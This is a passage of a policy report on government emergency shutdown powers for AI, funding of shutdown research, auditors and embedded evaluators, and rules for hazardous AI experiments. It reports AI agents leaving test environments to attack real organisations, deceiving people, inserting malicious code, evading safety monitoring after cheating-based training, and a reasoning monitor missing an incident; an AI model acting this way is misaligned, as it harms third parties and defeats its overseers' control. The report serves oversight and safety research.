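Letting the official act alone is worthwhile if more than about 66% of orders are justified. If the later review took 12 hours instead of 48, the threshold would fall to about 32%, because mistaken orders would do less harm. If a real emergency did $1 billion of damage an hour, letting the official act alone would be worthwhile even with the 48-hour review and only about one justified order in 14.

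A quick review after a shutdown can provide some of the protection that prior approval would. Under American surveillance law, for example, the attorney general can authorise surveillance without a court order in an emergency, but must apply to a judge within seven days.

When minutes matter, officials could also use authority delegated in advance. For example, a legislature or regulator could let a duty officer suspend up to 200 accounts for six hours, without further permission, if two independent monitors detect an attack on a hospital. A mistake would do fairly little harm. But rules written in advance may not fit the next incident, and an attacker who knew them could try to trigger a suspension. Delegation is therefore better suited to small, reversible measures than to a full shutdown.

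### Who should hold the power

A security department, a technical regulator, an independent board and the developer would each be likely to make different mistakes.

| Holder | Main advantage | Likely abuse or failure | Most useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security department | Intelligence and staff on duty at all hours | Uses secrecy to hide weak evidence or a political motive | A judge who can see the evidence |
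| Technical regulator | Understands the models and their controls | Grows too close to the companies it oversees | Evaluators whom the companies do not choose |
| Independent board | Less dependent on any one politician | Meets too slowly, or lacks current information | A member on call with power to act for a few hours |
| Developer | Knows the system and can act fastest | Protects its revenue, or cuts off a rival on a safety pretext | A duty to explain its decisions, with a government able to step in |

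Newsom says that leaving AI regulation to companies means "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). That is a good reason for a government backstop, but developers should act first because they are the fastest. California's plan would let the state intervene when a company refuses or is unable to act, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

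A technical regulator seems the best choice to issue the first government order, but the United States does not yet have one ready. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has not finished its security standards for agents, according to CyberScoop. A regulator would also need evidence from people willing to offend the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories they test. The state's panel suggested that officials might assign auditors to evaluations instead of letting companies hire them.

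An independent board could protect against political pressure, but American law makes its independence uncertain. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent labour boards while their lawsuits continued. A board may therefore be more useful for approving extensions of shutdown orders than for issuing urgent ones, with a court still able to overrule it.

The security department would then supply intelligence and help deliver orders, but would not decide alone how long a model stays off. In the election example, the Secretary would have to persuade a regulator that one disobedient agent justified a national shutdown, and persuade a board to extend it beyond 72 hours. If the regulator and the board both answered to the same president, the developer's best protection would still be a judge who could act that week.

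## Who would fund and carry out shutdown research

A judge reviewing a shutdown order would want to know whether a milder measure would have worked, and a regulator would want to know how often the monitor behind the order gives false alarms. Hardly anyone outside the developers could answer either question today. Researchers in several places work on parts of the problem, but no public body seems to be responsible for all of it.

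### What the research would have to produce

The work falls into four strands: stopping mechanisms, systems that accept shutdown, detection of emergencies, and exercises with governments and infrastructure operators.

Research on stopping mechanisms would be useful if it produced a failure rate that officials could rely on. For example, researchers might show that if they stop inference and revoke credentials together, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to halt a group of agents will fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, that takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If each trial used an eight-chip server for an hour, at $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $72,000, which many universities could afford. But a university would be testing an imitation of a developer's system. The most informative trials would use the developer's own servers, with its backup systems running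 and its engineers taking part. Testing chip-level off-switches would cost far more, because someone has to manufacture prototypes first.

Developers have some reason to do shutdown research, but most of the benefit of preventing a rare catastrophe goes to other people, and competitors can copy any method a company publishes. A company may even prefer not to test its kill switch too thoroughly, because plaintiffs could use the record of a failed test against it in court.

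To build systems that accept shutdown, researchers need a training method that also works in situations the training didn't cover, and a way to measure how much less useful it makes the system. An outside group could write several hundred shutdown scenarios, keep half of them secret and let a developer train on the rest. If a model did well on the published half and badly on the secret half, its training would not have carried over to new scenarios. The experiments with coin-collecting agents needed little computing power, but repeating them on a frontier model would mean redoing part of its post-training, which usually only the developer can do. Customers will pay for an agent that stops when they tell it to, but they are less likely to pay for good behaviour in an emergency they never expect to see, especially if the training makes the agent worse at long tasks.

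Detection research should produce published rates of false and missed alarms for monitors tested on misbehaviour their designers had not seen, and a better estimate of how often emergencies begin. Cheaper monitors would also be valuable, because companies would be less tempted to cut them back. This research depends more on records than on chips. The records it needs include agents' reasoning and internal messages, which are among the most sensitive data a developer holds. Each developer sees only its own incidents and may want to keep the embarrassing ones private.

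Since 1976 NASA has run the system through which American pilots confidentially report safety problems, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system but has NASA run it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. AI developers would probably also be more open with a research body that could not order a shutdown.

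Exercises should measure the time from the first alarm to a confirmed stop and identify faults to fix before the next attempt. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a similar exercise on Plum Island, off New York, where engineers practised restarting an electricity grid during a simulated cyberattack. A shutdown exercise could give engineers an isolated grid that relies on an AI model, then remove the model. This would need little computing power but a lot of time from control-room staff, hospital managers and officials. No developer can require all these people to take part, and two organisations can easily ignore a failure that occurs between them.

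### Possible hosts

The table compares the places that could do this work.

| Host | Mandate and money | Access to frontier models | Most suitable work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Large private budgets, with little duty to publish | Complete | Training models to accept shutdown | They would be judging their own products |
| Universities | Grants, and freedom to publish | Mostly through an API | New theories and small experiments | No view of real production systems |
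| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary standards and testing | By agreement with developers | Standards for stopping agents | Unstable money and priorities |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing, with about £66 million a year | By agreement with developers | Detection, and acceptance of shutdown | No power over foreign developers |
| National laboratories | Energy Department missions, including nuclear weapons | Some have had models installed on site | Exercises with physical infrastructure | Secrecy |
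| Independent verification organisations | Audits for paying clients | Whatever the contract allows | Checking that a switch works | Dependence on clients |
| A new dedicated body | For lawmakers to decide | Could have a legal right to it | Incident records and joint exercises | Years to set up |

Developers have the most money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, though probably only part of it will go to shutdown research.

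The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much less. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that in February 2025 NIST staff were bracing for firings, although sources thought the institute's technical experts might be spared. Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute that June. According to PYMNTS, its mandate then shifted towards American competitiveness, and in early 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to plan how developers should build and secure agents.

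Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, so a Commerce Secretary can change its purpose fairly easily. Two proposals would establish the center by statute. A draft by Trahan and Obernolte, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, would also authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would be ten times the 2024 figure, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. A Senate bill, summarised in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would also extend until 2035 NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts.

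Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded and already supports relevant research. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The institute also built RepliBench, a test of whether a model has the skills it would need to copy itself to other machines. If a model has those skills, stopping its known copies may not be enough. The institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to models, and some of the Alignment Project's money comes from developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The contributions are welcome, but the institute should not let contributors choose which projects test their models.

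National laboratories have equipment that nobody else can easily provide. Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale electricity grid for experiments, and Los Alamos has run OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer. Trahan and Obernolte's draft would have NIST and the Energy Department work with federal laboratories and companies to create AI security testbeds, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These testbeds could host the exercises strand of shutdown research. But the laboratories might classify the results, which would keep hospitals and utilities from learning what went wrong.

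An earlier version of California's SB 813, a bill on AI auditors, would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead gives the work to an existing state agency. Using an existing agency was probably quicker than setting up a new one, although it still has until 2028 to write the rules. A new body makes more sense for work that existing ones are badly placed to do, such as collecting confidential incident records from rival companies.

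### What the Stop Rogue AI Act would ask of NIST

Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House on 9 September. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling AI agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would explain how an organisation can:

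- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems;
- verify who built and operates each agent;
- monitor agents for data theft, hijacking or behaviour outside their limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, adds that NIST would have a year from enactment to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

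The bill would be most useful to the many businesses that have no tested way to stop an agent. It would not order anyone to shut down a model, and it calls for standards rather than experiments. A year is a short time to write a standard for revoking an agent's access if nobody has measured how well revocation works against an agent that is trying to keep its access. The sponsors' announcement mentions no new money for NIST, so the agency might have to rely heavily on companies that sell security products. One supporter, Infoblox, sells services based on the internet's domain name system and praised the bill for using that system to discover agents. The method may be sensible, but NIST should want independent trials before recommending it.

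### California's rules for auditors

SB 813, one of two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. They must also stay free of those companies' control, and the agency must write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation if conflicts of interest impair its independence.

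The payment rule prevents a company from buying a favourable report outright, but an auditor that earns a quarter of its income from one developer will still worry about next year's contract. SB 813 also makes audits voluntary. It gives companies a legal incentive to get one, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can consider an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that wants an audit mainly for its defence in court may look for a lenient auditor.

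AB 1405 regulates the auditors more closely. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess systems they helped to design, or work for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. They also may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have banned them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, which would have done more to discourage them from pleasing a future employer. The agency estimated that the scheme, in an earlier form, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

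The law's best provision for shutdown research requires auditors to describe the limits of each audit, including any material gaps in their access. A reader could then tell whether the auditor had watched a switch stop real servers or had only read the company's account of it. But the auditor gives this report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to send it to the state. It is also unclear whether the law would cover an audit of a kill switch, since no California law yet requires a switch. It might if the developer had promised a switch in its published safety framework, which state law requires the developer to follow.

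Newsom's September order told agencies to speed up both laws, according to Random Lengths News. The panel he convened then went further, recommending that the state license auditors and be able to revoke their licences, CalMatters reported. According to UA.News, auditors would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings. Some good evidence from another field supports the panel's suggestion that officials assign the auditors. In Gujarat, India, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Others received randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might check their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories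 polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that assignment alone would be enough. Measuring smoke is easier than measuring whether an agent would resist shutdown. But a second team could repeat a sample of shutdown tests, much as the inspectors in Gujarat repeated the readings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once may miss important risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally, and many depend on the company's monitors and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the conclusion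 is right for shutdown, because a working switch includes staff, servers and permissions.

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says independence rules out those that hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

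Accenture is much too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has other reasons to want a good relationship. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which seems a reasonable rule for anyone certifying a kill switch. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. This would avoid the conflict but limit how many people the non-profits could send.

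METR's team at Anthropic has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The team could do more by concentrating on a narrow question, such as whether Anthropic can stop every agent it is running.

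On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised. He hopes the arrangement is a first step.

The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about what evaluators may publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information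 but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

Shutdown research needs some secrecy because a report that explains exactly how to defeat a switch would help attackers. A regulator could receive the full report, while the public learned the failure rate and the number of redactions. Another proposal in the talks, meant to protect trade secrets, would bar evaluators from working inside two laboratories at the same time. This would do more damage because there are few qualified evaluators, and someone has to compare the companies' switches.

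Access also depends on whether employees feel able to talk. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report the auditor's misconduct, but not a developer's employee who tells an auditor about a broken switch. An agreement with embedded evaluators should therefore specify what staff may tell them.

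### Grants, levies, prizes and procurement

**Grants** suit research whose results nobody can specify in advance, such as new ways to train a model to accept shutdown. Universities can take part, and researchers can publish their results even if the method fails. But a grant does not give researchers access to a developer's servers, so the funder would have to negotiate that separately.

**Levies** make the companies that create the risk pay for the research, and can provide steady money without a yearly appropriation. California's panel suggested a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud, rather than to shutdown research. CalCompute could still give universities some of the computing power they lack. Its framework is due to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8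 of the Government Code*.

An audit surcharge would probably raise too little money and would discourage larger audits. If five developers each spent $20 million a year on audits, a 10% surcharge would raise $10 million, and each developer could reduce its bill by buying a smaller audit. A 0.1% levy on revenue from AI models would raise $50 million from a single developer with $50 billion a year in such revenue, without making audits more expensive. The developer would lobby hard against the levy, and lawmakers would have to keep the money out of the general budget.

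**Prizes** pay only for success, so they need a target that judges can check. The Senate bill includes a Grand Challenges programme that would expire after five years. One challenge could be to find and stop 1,000 harmless agents, some of them hidden, within ten minutes and without interrupting a mock hospital. A useful precedent is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which in August 2025 paid $8.5 million to three teams whose systems could find and repair software flaws automatically. It had given small companies and finalists money beforehand, because many good teams cannot afford to work for years on the chance of winning. A prize would be a poor way to find a model that accepts shutdown, since competitors would train their models to pass the judges' test.

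**Procurement** creates a market for controls that work. The Stop Rogue AI Act would apply NIST's standards to federal contractors, who would then want products that met them. A government could also promise to buy a certain number of chips with off-switches if a design survives independent attack, since manufacturers have little reason to build such chips without a buyer. However, procurement reaches only companies that want government business, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how an administration can use contract terms to apply political pressure. Publishing the same technical requirements for every bidder would make that harder.

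## How hazardous shutdown research would be regulated

Grants and prizes for shutdown research would pay for more experiments with agents that might resist being stopped. To test a switch against such an agent, researchers may have to build the agent, give it realistic targets and turn off the filters that normally restrain it. American law does not specifically require a licence or an outside review for this work, and most of the possible rules are still only ideas. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, would exclude testing from its definition of an incident.

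### How the research can do harm

The most familiar danger is that an agent leaves its test and attacks real computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An experiment can also produce something hazardous.

Some researchers create badly behaved models on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model trained on 80 sets of tasks in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. It had misbehaved less before this training, which is useful evidence that cheating during training can make a model dangerous. But anyone who stole the weights would have a capable model that already tended to evade its operators.

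Anthropic made the experiment safer by having another language model generate the result of every action, so no command reached a real computer. But a model may behave differently if it detects that its environment is simulated.

Publishing a weakness in a shutdown switch helps developers repair it and criminals exploit it. Future models may learn about the weakness too, because developers train them on text from the internet.

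Tools for disabling systems remotely are dangerous if someone steals them. The US National Security Agency had a tool called EternalBlue for breaking into computers running Windows. Hackers published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. A stolen tool for halting AI agents could also keep working against hospitals that were slow to update their software.

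### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments. Neither company had checked every connection beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran. By the time it published the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

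That search missed an incident from January. Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting records for an investigation it had asked METR to conduct. In September, Anthropic reported that it had since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that the models were reckless. Its researchers had rerun parts of the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Officials should therefore treat a company's early account of an incident as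 provisional, especially if it relies on what the model wrote about itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident in July, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive people and to get malicious code into public software. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, as did one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

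These rates do not apply to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed.

The activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover it until 28 July, when it stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so it found the activity only through general security monitoring. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admits it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough.

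The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and refers to earlier reports of breaches at three laboratories involving the same testing vendor. A mistake by a shared vendor can affect several developers at once, so rules that covered only developers would miss an important source of risk.

Anthropic and AISI have since tightened their supervision. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them after asking testers to commit to new practices. By default, a test should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what it may not touch, and run a live monitor that can end the test. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is also introducing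 live monitoring.

### The testing exemption in the AI Kill Switch Act

The House bill counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exemption makes sense because a shutdown test works by giving a model the chance to disobey. Without the exemption, a company whose model resisted in 30 of 1,000 trials might have to report 30 incidents, and officials could order a shutdown over behaviour the company was trying to discover. Companies would probably respond by testing less.

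It is much less clear whether the exemption covers a test in which the agent escapes. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, red-teaming takes place in a "controlled environment", but the draft does not define "structured testing". A government lawyer could argue that an environment is no longer controlled once an agent has entered a stranger's computer. The company's lawyer could reply that the run was still "other structured testing", which the draft does not require to be controlled.

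The bill's wording seems to favor the company. If all structured testing had to take place in a controlled environment, the bill would not need to list that as an extra condition for red-teaming. But the government has the better argument from the bill's purpose. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, pointed to the OpenAI incident when he called the bill urgent. It would be odd if the law did not cover the event its sponsor used to justify it, but a court might still follow the wording.

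Even without the exemption, an escape would have to fit one of the bill's four kinds of incident. None of the escapes described here is known to have killed anyone or caused $100 million in damage. The most likely category is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. But Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been given. A company could therefore argue that only the method was unintended.

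An unreleased model might also fall outside the bill if only the company's own staff use it, because the bill applies only when a company has offered the model to a third party. An outside vendor that tests the model through an API arguably counts as a third party. But the model has still produced no revenue, so the bill would cover the company only if revenue from all its models counts together.

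The Secretary of Homeland Security could extend the bill to unreleased models when updating the definitions of covered companies and technology each year. The bill does not give the Secretary the same power over the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exemption itself.

Congress could do this by ending the exemption when a test affects a computer, account or person without the necessary permission. A model that disobeyed in a sealed laboratory would remain exempt. If an agent broke into a real company's computers, the developer would have to report it even if it had already stopped the agent, though officials would then rarely need to order a shutdown.

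### Registration, licences and review boards

With a register, officials would know who was running dangerous tests and whom to call. If one had existed in July, Hugging Face could have asked the regulator which laboratories were running large cybersecurity tests that week. A licence goes further by requiring researchers to get permission before they start.

American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must already register with the government, and people with access to them must pass a security check. These rules have not prevented serious mistakes. Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, sent live anthrax to other laboratories for more than a decade because its staff believed that radiation had killed the samples. Their checks were not good enough to detect the surviving bacteria, and the problem was discovered only in 2015, when a private company grew the bacteria.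 Anthropic's assumption that its tests had no internet access was a similar mistake. Registration would not have corrected either mistake, but an independent check of the samples or the connection might have.

A review board can ask whether an experiment is worth its risk and whether a safer version would answer the same question. In 2017 the US health department set up a special review for research likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. Only a handful of projects were reviewed over the next five years. Agencies had to refer a project if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create such a pathogen. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised that test as too vague.

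Rules for AI experiments should therefore depend on things that are easy to check, such as whether the agent can reach the internet, and not on whether someone calls the work shutdown research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, so it would make little sense to license safety researchers while leaving equally dangerous capability tests unregulated.

British rules on genetically modified microbes vary with the risk. Laboratories generally notify the regulator before lower-risk work with these organisms, but need its consent for the most dangerous. A similar system for AI might look like this:

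| Experiment | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Simple agents in a simulated world, such as those that collect coins | None beyond ordinary records |
| A frontier model with its filters off, in a sealed environment | Registration and a containment standard |
| A capable model trained to resist shutdown | Approval by a review board, and strict security for the weights |
| A capable agent with its filters off and access to the internet | Approval by a review board, and a live monitor that can end the test |
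| A tool that could disable other people's systems | Approval by a review board, and tests only on systems whose owners agree |

AISI has the expertise to review such experiments, but it should not approve its own. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright, a site in southern England that a government-funded institute shared with a private vaccine company. It probably escaped through old, leaking drains, which the organisations involved had discussed replacing for years without finding the money. The government department that licensed and inspected the site was also one of the institute's main customers. After the outbreak, the government moved the inspections to a separate safety regulator.

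### Containment standards and independent monitors

Anthropic's practices for outside testers are a reasonable first draft of a containment standard, but a mandatory version would need requirements that an inspector can check. For example, a separate program could try to reach the internet before each run and block the run if it connects.

A time limit would also help. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If each run had paused every four hours until a person read a summary of the agent's network activity, reviewers would have had at least two chances per run to notice the problem. The pauses would delay long tests, and a tired reviewer might approve the next four hours without reading the summary carefully.

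A fixed standard will become outdated as models improve, because next year's model may escape an environment that contains this year's. Anthropic asks testers to have the model try to escape the test environment before the real evaluation. They should do this under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment.

Monitoring also has to cover more than the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of its incidents, the monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

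Independent monitors can check a company's explanation as well as its equipment, but they need the right to publish what they find. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Under newer, better terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR's embedded team can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited material, such as customer data and certain details of how its models work.

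METR has a separate agreement to investigate the four incidents. METR can see records from outside the period when the incidents happened and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

Redactions can still weaken an outside report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR study, separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents, that found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR said that Anthropic's redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details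 could give others "a road map" for going faster. A company could use a similar argument to redact a report on how an agent defeated its kill switch. An official with access to the full report could judge whether the redacted passages were dangerous to publish or only embarrassing to the company.

### Reporting incidents and publishing weaknesses

The owner of an attacked system should hear about the attack before the public does, because they may need to change passwords immediately. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. A law could reasonably require notice within one day.

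A reporting deadline only takes effect once someone notices the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January, so testers should also have to search their records after every high-risk test. Software can do most of this work. In Anthropic's largest search, an automated first stage reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude then reviewed those.

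The software industry handles newly discovered weaknesses through a well-established practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher privately tells the software's maker about a flaw and agrees to wait before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Waiting until a fixed deadline gives the maker both time to prepare a repair and a reason to hurry.

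Confidential warnings about a flaw can fail if too few people receive them. In June 2017 researchers told Intel about flaws in its processors, later called Meltdown and Spectre. The companies involved planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out part of the problem from public changes to the Linux operating system, and the news broke about a week early. Many smaller cloud companies and the US government's computer emergency team had received no warning. If several AI developers used the same kind of switch, a researcher who found a flaw in it would need a confidential way to warn them all.

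Some weaknesses in AI shutdown would be harder to repair than ordinary software flaws. A developer might have to retrain the model, and nobody can force people to update open weights they have already downloaded. In those cases, researchers could publish the failure rate and advice on how to protect against the weakness, but share the full method only with people who need it to develop a repair.

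After the attack on his company, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "will be solved in the open" and not by a single company working in secret, according to Reason. Too much secrecy would prevent other researchers from checking results and make it harder for small companies to defend themselves. These are stronger reasons to publish successful defences and known failure rates than to publish instructions for defeating a switch that nobody has repaired.

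Researchers and reviewers should agree on what to publish before the experiment starts. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu viruses so that the viruses could spread through the air between ferrets. By the time a US advisory board asked the teams to leave key details out of their papers, the experiments were finished and one team had already presented its results at a conference. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full.

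### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

People who find weaknesses often worry that the company concerned will sue them. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order to stop three students from giving a talk on flaws in its ticket system. The conference had already handed out their slides, and the authority's court filing made public a confidential report the students had written for it. The order lapsed ten days later. The lawsuit may also have made other researchers less willing to warn the authority about flaws.

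In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. To qualify, the research must aim to test or repair security, and researchers must try to avoid harming anyone. A later administration could withdraw this policy, and it doesn't stop companies or state prosecutors from bringing a case. An AI developer can also close the account of a researcher who breaks its terms of service, which could end a project without a lawsuit.

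A law could protect researchers from prosecution, lawsuits by the developer and loss of access if they met the containment standard, kept proper logs and reported any escape promptly. They should still need a hospital's permission to test a switch it relies on, and victims of an escaped agent should still be able to claim compensation. Large laboratories could pay such claims themselves, while universities would probably need insurance or a government guarantee.

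### How much useful work the rules might prevent

In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The definition covered much research that officials wanted to continue, and they later exempted 10 of the 21 affected projects, including work on MERS that could help develop treatments.

The same could happen with AI. OpenAI prioritized safety research when stricter security rules interrupted its work on Astra, but a university without well-protected systems might have to abandon its research.

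Suppose, for illustration, that researchers run 100 hazardous tests a year, each with a 1% chance of escaping and doing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year. If a board reviewed every test, it would prevent 80% of this damage, or $4 million. But the reviews would cost $20,000 each, or $2 million in total, and researchers would abandon ten tests because of the extra work. If each of those tests would have found faults whose repair was worth $300,000, abandoning them would lose another $3 million. The review requirement would leave the public $1 million a year worse off.

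Now suppose that 20 of the tests carry 90% of the risk and the board reviews only those. It would prevent $3.6 million of damage. The reviews would cost $400,000, and researchers would abandon two tests worth $600,000, so the public would gain a net $2.6 million. The real figures are unknown, and a single test might cause a catastrophe or reveal a fault that would have led to one. But the example shows why reviewers should spend their time on the most dangerous experiments.

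Delay is easier to control than the other drawbacks of review. Regulations could require a board to decide within 15 working days and give written reasons for refusing. If the board missed the deadline, the researchers could appeal to a senior official, but they should not be able to start a high-risk test without approval. A board could also approve a series of similar tests at once, as long as the researchers sought new approval before using a more capable model or giving the agent new access.
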